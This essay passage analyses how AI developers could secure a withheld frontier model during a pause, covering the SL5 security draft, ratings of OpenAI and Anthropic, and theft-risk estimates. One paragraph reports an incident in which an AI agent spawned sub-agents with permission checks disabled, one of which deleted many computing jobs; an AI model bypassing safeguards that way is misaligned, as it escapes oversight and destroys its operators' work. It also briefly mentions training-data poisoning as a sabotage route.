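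The annual change of shares could make deletion the default. Each year the custodians would have to decide to keep the model, and if fewer than three renewed their shares and all of them destroyed the old ones, nobody could recover the key. Disagreement would then destroy the model, whereas it preserved the smallpox virus because governments had to agree before anyone destroyed it. But a war, a legal dispute or a few missed appointments could also destroy the model.

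## The security a long pause would need

Dividing an encryption key among custodians protects a model that nobody runs, but if staff keep using a withheld model, its weights are unencrypted in the chips that run it. The developer may then have to defend them for years against the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has drafted a standard for such a defence, with help from data-centre operators, government specialists and security staff at AI companies.

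### What the SL5 standard requires

Version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out in March. It is written mainly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research and would earn more by using its best model internally than by selling it. A developer that withholds such a model but keeps using it would be in much the same position.

Anyone who can reach the protected network has to work in a "Red Zone", built to the rules American intelligence agencies follow for rooms where they handle their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproofed barrier, normally without windows. Computers give off faint radio signals from which a capable state can extract information, so shielding blocks those signals. People enter through two interlocking doors, and the standard bans wireless devices, cameras and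 microphones inside.

The network has no connection to the outside world. Only "Weight Enclaves" within it can read the weights, and each enclave sits in a single building. Researchers can't write code interactively inside an enclave, so they have to test and sign it elsewhere before it can run there. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so that copying the weights out would take too long even if nobody noticed.

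Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how low that limit should be. It would have to account for compressed copies. At one gigabyte a day, copying out a two-terabyte model would take five and a half years, but compressing it to a quarter of its size would cut that to about 16 months.

The chips need to keep the weights secret even from the computers that control them. They should encrypt everything they send to each other, run only signed code and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for some of this protection, and commercial designs are not intended to stop an attacker with physical access to the hardware.

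Developers would also vet their suppliers and their suppliers' suppliers, inspect critical parts with X-rays and other methods, and test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. An attacker could plant material in outside data to sabotage a model during training, so under the standard developers would keep such data in a separate area until it passes screening. Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody can yet screen it reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

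Staff fall into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone completes a private version of the questionnaire that the American government uses for security clearances. People at the third level report foreign contacts, those at the fourth also report travel, and those at the fifth accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Only fifth-level staff may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and at least two of them must be there at all times.

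### Why the slowest work comes first

The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. A chip designer has to include security features before sending a design to the factory, so a developer that asks for them once the chips are on sale is too late.

Buildings pose a similar problem. A 2025 study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government, concluded that even the most advanced data centres then under construction were probably vulnerable to theft and sabotage, according to TIME's *Exclusive Report*. Edouard Harris, one of the study's authors, warned that companies could end up with dozens of sites they "can't" retrofit to the necessary standard. Many important components were on back order for several years. The authors also heard of an attack on a large American company's AI data centre in which intruders stole intellectual property, but TIME does not name the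 company or mention model weights.

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. This timeline roughly matches RAND's 2024 estimate that the strongest measures would take five years. According to AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that follows AI companies' safety policies, reaching SL5 in much less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive.

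Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate what compliance would cost. The $1 billion figure in their draft is the budget of the attackers they want to stop. A defender's costs would depend heavily on how many data centres it had to protect, which is a reason to keep the most dangerous models in very few places.

SL5 may arrive too late for the models it is meant to protect. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor on its own. If either forecast is right, a company could have such a model a year or more before it has an SL5 facility to keep it in.

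### How OpenAI and Anthropic rate today

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters summary carried by Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

In the newspaper report *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes one critic on the record. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, published before that report in mid-2026, also put the leading companies at roughly SL3. The two estimates agree, but they may draw on the same people and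 documents.

Politis' *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic* relays the companies' replies to the newspaper, neither of which gave a different rating. Anthropic accepted that it needed to invest more, and OpenAI said it used several layers of defence, including AI.

A company rated SL3 can still have some stronger protections. Attack Surface AI notes that Anthropic lets only pre-approved software run on employees' devices, which is an SL4 measure. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, but it uses network settings to do this, while SL4 calls for limits built into hardware. Each of RAND's levels includes all the measures from the levels below it, so a company can have several SL4 measures and still miss SL3 because of one gap.

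### What Anthropic admits

Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026. According to a security commentator's reading of it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), the company says its protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that attack through a series of previously unknown flaws. The company also says that no leading developer can stop such attackers.

Anthropic's admission of its own weakness is good evidence, since a company gains little by exaggerating its flaws. Its claim about other developers is weaker evidence, because it can't inspect their defences and has an interest in not looking worse than they do.

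Anthropic's February risk report uses "sophisticated insider" for anyone, however unskilled, who has or can request access to systems that process the weights. AI Lab Watch argues that this probably excludes many employees from the threats the company's security is meant to stop, and that many outsiders could get in by hacking one of them. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes an earlier version of the policy, which covered the threat from ordinary employees but not "state-compromised" ones, so an employee could fall outside its protections once a foreign government recruited him.

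To guard against insiders, Anthropic requires a second employee to approve any request for access to weights and makes people with privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* counts more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The August report lists ten of them but blacks out caveats to six, so outsiders can't tell how well those six work.

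The August report also covers what appears to be the April intrusion into Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the intrusion from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes. Its investigation found that nobody had taken weights or breached its core networks. The quick response is reassuring, but without the tip Anthropic might have continued to miss the intrusion.

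According to rud.is, Anthropic also expects theft to become more tempting as it blocks other ways of exploiting its models, for example by checking customers' identities and making distillation harder. Withholding a model blocks most of those other ways at once.

### Which developers planned to stop states

In 2025 AI Lab Watch compared the published security plans of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. None set out a credible way to reach SL5. OpenAI's standard for models with "high" capabilities was so vague that it could have meant little more than SL2, and the company had not yet written its standard for "critical" ones. Google DeepMind recommended roughly SL4 for models that could do AI research almost without humans, but described this as a recommendation for the whole industry.

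Anthropic made the strongest written commitment, saying its next security standard would protect weights from "state-level adversaries", but it had not specified how. All three companies also allowed themselves to do less if a rival went ahead without similar protection.

Anthropic weakened its written plan in February 2026 by changing SL4 from its own commitment into advice for the industry, although it has done a lot of practical security work since. OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to add safeguards while developing a model with critical capabilities, whether or not it would release the model. In August 2026, OpenAI held back work on Astra because of such a requirement. Attack Surface AI describes OpenAI's rule as an exception among developers' policies but criticizes the company for giving few details of the extra security.

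Security officers from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft, which suggests that people inside the companies take the problem seriously. But the draft notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse it, and their help does not oblige either company to build anything.

Many of these policies also set conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards can't manage the risk, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But if weak security triggers the halt, the developer begins its pause with a model it has already judged too dangerous to hold with its current security.

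### How the kind of pause changes the requirement

The risk of theft depends heavily on what the developer does with the model, as an invented example shows. Suppose an intelligence service has 20 independent ways to reach the weights of a model on sale, and each has a 2 percent chance of working each year. The chance of a theft that year is about 33 percent. Suppose also that withholding the model makes the service try harder, so that each remaining route has a 6 percent chance of working.

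If the developer stops selling the model but its staff keep using it, five of the 20 routes might close. The other 15 would give the service a 60 percent chance of success each year. If the developer shelves the model offline, perhaps three routes remain: breaking into the vault, corrupting the people who guard it and finding a forgotten copy. The chance then falls to 17 percent, about half the risk for a model on sale, even though the service is trying harder.

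To reduce the internally used model's risk to the same 17 percent, the developer would have to make each of its 15 routes about five times harder to use. Most of the SL5 standard is meant to do that while keeping the model usable.

Anthropic already has a withheld model, which it calls "Model 2". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and reserved for internal use. It scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory models it never intended to release, so the company may not be withholding it because it is dangerous. A thief who wanted to speed up AI research would still have good reason to prefer it to Mythos 5.

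Internal use is also hard to supervise. rud.is recounts an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging this employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents because of this damage, which an agent that quietly copied files would not have caused. The company has since added controls that would probably have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but it still does not monitor all use of its sensitive clusters.

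A shelved model avoids these problems and needs few of the measures in the SL5 draft. Its developer needs no special chips, encrypted links between sites, limits on outgoing data or screening of incoming data. Guards also have longer to respond to an alarm, because the standard allows 15 minutes when protected material is locked in approved containers but only five when it lies in the open. The developer still has to withstand a top-priority operation, but it can concentrate on one room and a handful of people.

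A short hold on release changes much less. Over three months, the internally used model in the example would have a 21 percent chance of being stolen if the service stepped up its efforts at once, and about 7 percent if it had no time to do so, compared with about 10 percent for the model on sale. A thief would also lose much of his advantage when the developer released the model.

A developer that stops before training has no new weights to protect, but its older models, code and research remain exposed. The SL5 standard covers code and research as well as weights.

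| Kind of pause | Chance of theft in the example | What a thief gains | Security to aim for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month hold on release | 7 to 21% over the hold | Exclusive use until the release | All of SL3, plus any SL4 measures that staff can apply at once |
| Long internal use | 60% a year | Exclusive use for years, including for AI research | SL5 |
| Shelved and offline | 17% a year | The same | A vault and custodians that can withstand a state, and a thorough search for stray copies |
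| Stop before training | None for the new model, 33% a year for an older model on sale | Older models, code and plans | Ordinary security now, and SL5 ready before training starts |

A developer also has to know which of its models belong in the second row. Attack Surface AI points out that companies make many internal variants, including versions without safeguards and versions trained to misbehave for research, and may never test how dangerous some of them are. It proposes that companies list and assess every variant. Those that pose more risk than the company's best public model would get at least SL4, which is protection against the standard operations of leading intelligence agencies.

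### Starting before the pause

Security measures that take years to put in place help most if the developer starts them before it needs them. Suppose a developer uses a withheld model internally during a three-year pause, and the chance of theft is 25 percent a year under its present security and 5 percent a year under SL5. If it starts upgrading to SL5 on the first day of the pause and finishes after two and a half years, the chance of a theft during the pause is about 53 percent. If it has prepared enough to switch to SL5 within six months, the chance is about 24 percent. If SL5 is in place from the first day, the chance is about 14 percent.

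Even a six-month switch is slow for a company that relies only on its own lead. It would use up two-thirds of a nine-month lead, the most Greenblatt allows under Plan C, and would outlast a two-month lead.

A developer that starts work on a secure site too late can lock the model in a vault until the site is ready. If the vault held the theft rate at 5 percent a year, the three-year risk would again be about 14 percent. But the developer couldn't use or study the model for two and a half years, which might defeat the purpose of a pause meant for safety research. As a compromise, the developer could unlock it only for the most important experiments and run them on a small isolated system.

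In May 2024 RAND listed security steps that companies could finish within a year, such as gathering all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access and hiring outsiders to attack their defences. Few companies had taken these steps at the time. AI Lab Watch suggests starting with work that later AI will not speed up much. Finding software flaws can probably wait for better models, as Anthropic's 18,000 recent repairs suggest, but construction has to start early, and new hardware features have to be designed into chips before they are made.

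### What isolation costs during a pause

Developers have not moved to SL5 partly because it would slow them down. Rosen said that cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling supply chains and restricting staff access would slow work on models and have a real economic cost, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. AI Lab Watch concludes that a company acting alone would become less competitive, so strong security requires developers to act together.

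A pause removes some of the drawbacks of strict security. A withheld model has no customers, so it can be kept on a network with no outside connections. Keeping each enclave in one building might make it impossible to train a model across several data centres, which Thiergart and colleagues list as a major open problem, but this wouldn't affect a developer that has stopped training.

Isolation would still slow safety research. Suppose it cut the pace of all research by 30 percent. A developer racing an equally fast rival would lose 3.6 months of its lead each year and use up a nine-month lead in two and a half years. A developer that had stopped training would need about 17 months to do a year's worth of safety research. Thieves would have five more months, but at the theft rates in the last example, the total risk of theft would fall from 25 percent over 12 months without isolation to 7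 percent over 17 months with it.

A company that withholds a model from sale but uses it to build the next one is still racing, so the delays SL5 causes set it back as much as they would without a pause. This makes it the company most tempted to put off SL5, even though its model needs that protection most.

Strict security is also unpleasant to work under, and few researchers would choose to spend their days in a windowless room without a phone. Attack Surface AI urges companies to ask staff what they could tolerate before designing new controls, because plans that ignore the people affected tend to fail. If a company applied these conditions only to one withheld model and the team that studies it, it would spare everyone else and could learn what works before extending the rules.

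### What governments could add

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough to stop a state. Employers can't see the records that government investigators use, and laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely they can monitor employees. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that governments could help by awarding classified contracts, sharing information or passing new laws. Government contractors can also get stronger encryption equipment than ordinary companies, and possibly chips from factories that the Defense Department trusts.

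Several people outside the task force want more government involvement. Rosen asks for classified assessments of who is attacking the companies and for expert help. Attack Surface AI recommends that the American government contribute technical advice and money. Anthropic has called for continued cooperation between governments and technology companies, according to Free Press Journal. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA before becoming a deputy national security adviser, places more responsibility on the companies, which she said "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

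Of these requests, intelligence about a planned theft could help a developer within days, while money for secure buildings would take years to have an effect. A legal requirement could solve the competitive problem that advice and money leave in place, because every developer would have to accept the same delay. RAND meant its security levels as guidelines rather than a compliance regime, so lawmakers would first have to turn them into rules that an inspector could check.

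Someone independent would also have to check each company's security. AI Lab Watch notes that a company can't easily prove how secure it is, so its rivals will suspect it of cutting corners even when it isn't. Under the SL5 draft, a company's own security chief certifies its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question because they are unsure how much that certificate would be worth compared with a government's. Government inspectors could settle that doubt for domestic rivals, but a foreign government asked to join the same pause might not trust them.
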